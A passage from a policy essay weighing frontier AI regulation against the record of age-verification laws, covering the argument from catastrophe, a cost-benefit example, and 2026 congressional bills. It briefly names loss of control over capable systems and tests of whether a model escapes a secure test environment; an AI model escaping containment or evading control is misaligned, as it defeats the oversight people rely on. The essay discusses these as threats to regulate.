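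The warning about scope expansion is the argument about age checks that applies best to rules on AI developers. A rule about who may use a model has the same structure as one about who may enter a website, and the same firms can enforce both.

### The argument from catastrophe

Supporters of frontier rules can concede most of what critics say about measurement and use it to argue for acting early. If an age limit fails, some children will be harmed, but a government can study the results and repeal or improve the law in time to protect others. After a pandemic made with an AI's help, or the loss of control over a very capable system, there may be no chance to apply the lessons. Insisting on the kind of evidence that exists for pornography laws would mean waiting for the event the rules are meant to prevent.

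Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, makes a similar argument from the history of social media. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), adding that Congress cannot fail on AI. He is warning against inaction, so the weak results of age checks don't refute his point, but they do suggest that a legislature can act and still fail.

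Critics can answer that this reasoning would justify any control. If the imagined disaster is bad enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs any harm the control does, and nobody can prove the control was useless because the disaster can't be observed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thinks an administration that vets models before release could use its power to block a company's revenue to demand concessions, first on safety and later on what the models may say. The institute compares this to the Chinese government's veto over AI products.

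Anthropic has made part of this argument, although it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. In its June statement, it said that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Even when a possible disaster is enormous, each control has to be justified by how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and outside testing would reduce its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would be worth $1 billion a year, far more than a cost of $200 million. Now suppose that also checking every user's identity would reduce the probability by another 0.001 percentage points, at a cost of $500 million. That reduction would be worth only $10 million a year, so a sensible legislature would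 not require the checks.

The critics' best response is that these probabilities are guesses, and that people who fear human extinction will replace $1 trillion with a number so large that the identity checks pass too. This is a real weakness. But if the stakes are that high, a control that backfires also does more harm, for example by keeping defenders from a tool they need or by giving one president power over the most capable AI. Testers can also gather evidence before a disaster by checking whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or escapes from a secure test environment. If a law lets officials block a release only after a published test shows such a danger, it has a limit that the order against Anthropic lacked.

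The argument from catastrophe is a good reason not to require proof from past disasters before passing a frontier AI law, but it does little to justify any particular control. The record of age checks can help in judging controls that require users to identify themselves.

### Did child safety help frontier rules?

Leicht feared that narrow laws on children would use up the support for broader ones, while Weiss hoped they would make broader ones easier to pass. The events of 2026 provide little evidence for either view. The House passed its children's package in June, and the FRONTIER Act appeared on July 23, so worry about children had not exhausted Congress's interest in AI. But Leicht's prediction was about what legislatures would pass, and no frontier bill had become law by early December.

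Interest in rules for frontier AI seems to have come mostly from concern about national security rather than children. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do to computer security. Trump officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously.

Some of the same people are involved in both debates. Schiff also co-sponsored the SAFE KIDS Act on chatbots, and he cites Congress's failure on social media to argue for frontier rules. Anthropic's proposal separates child safety from frontier AI by letting states keep regulating child safety even if Congress overrode their frontier laws. That would protect the state chatbot laws but leave in place the patchwork that worries Brundage.
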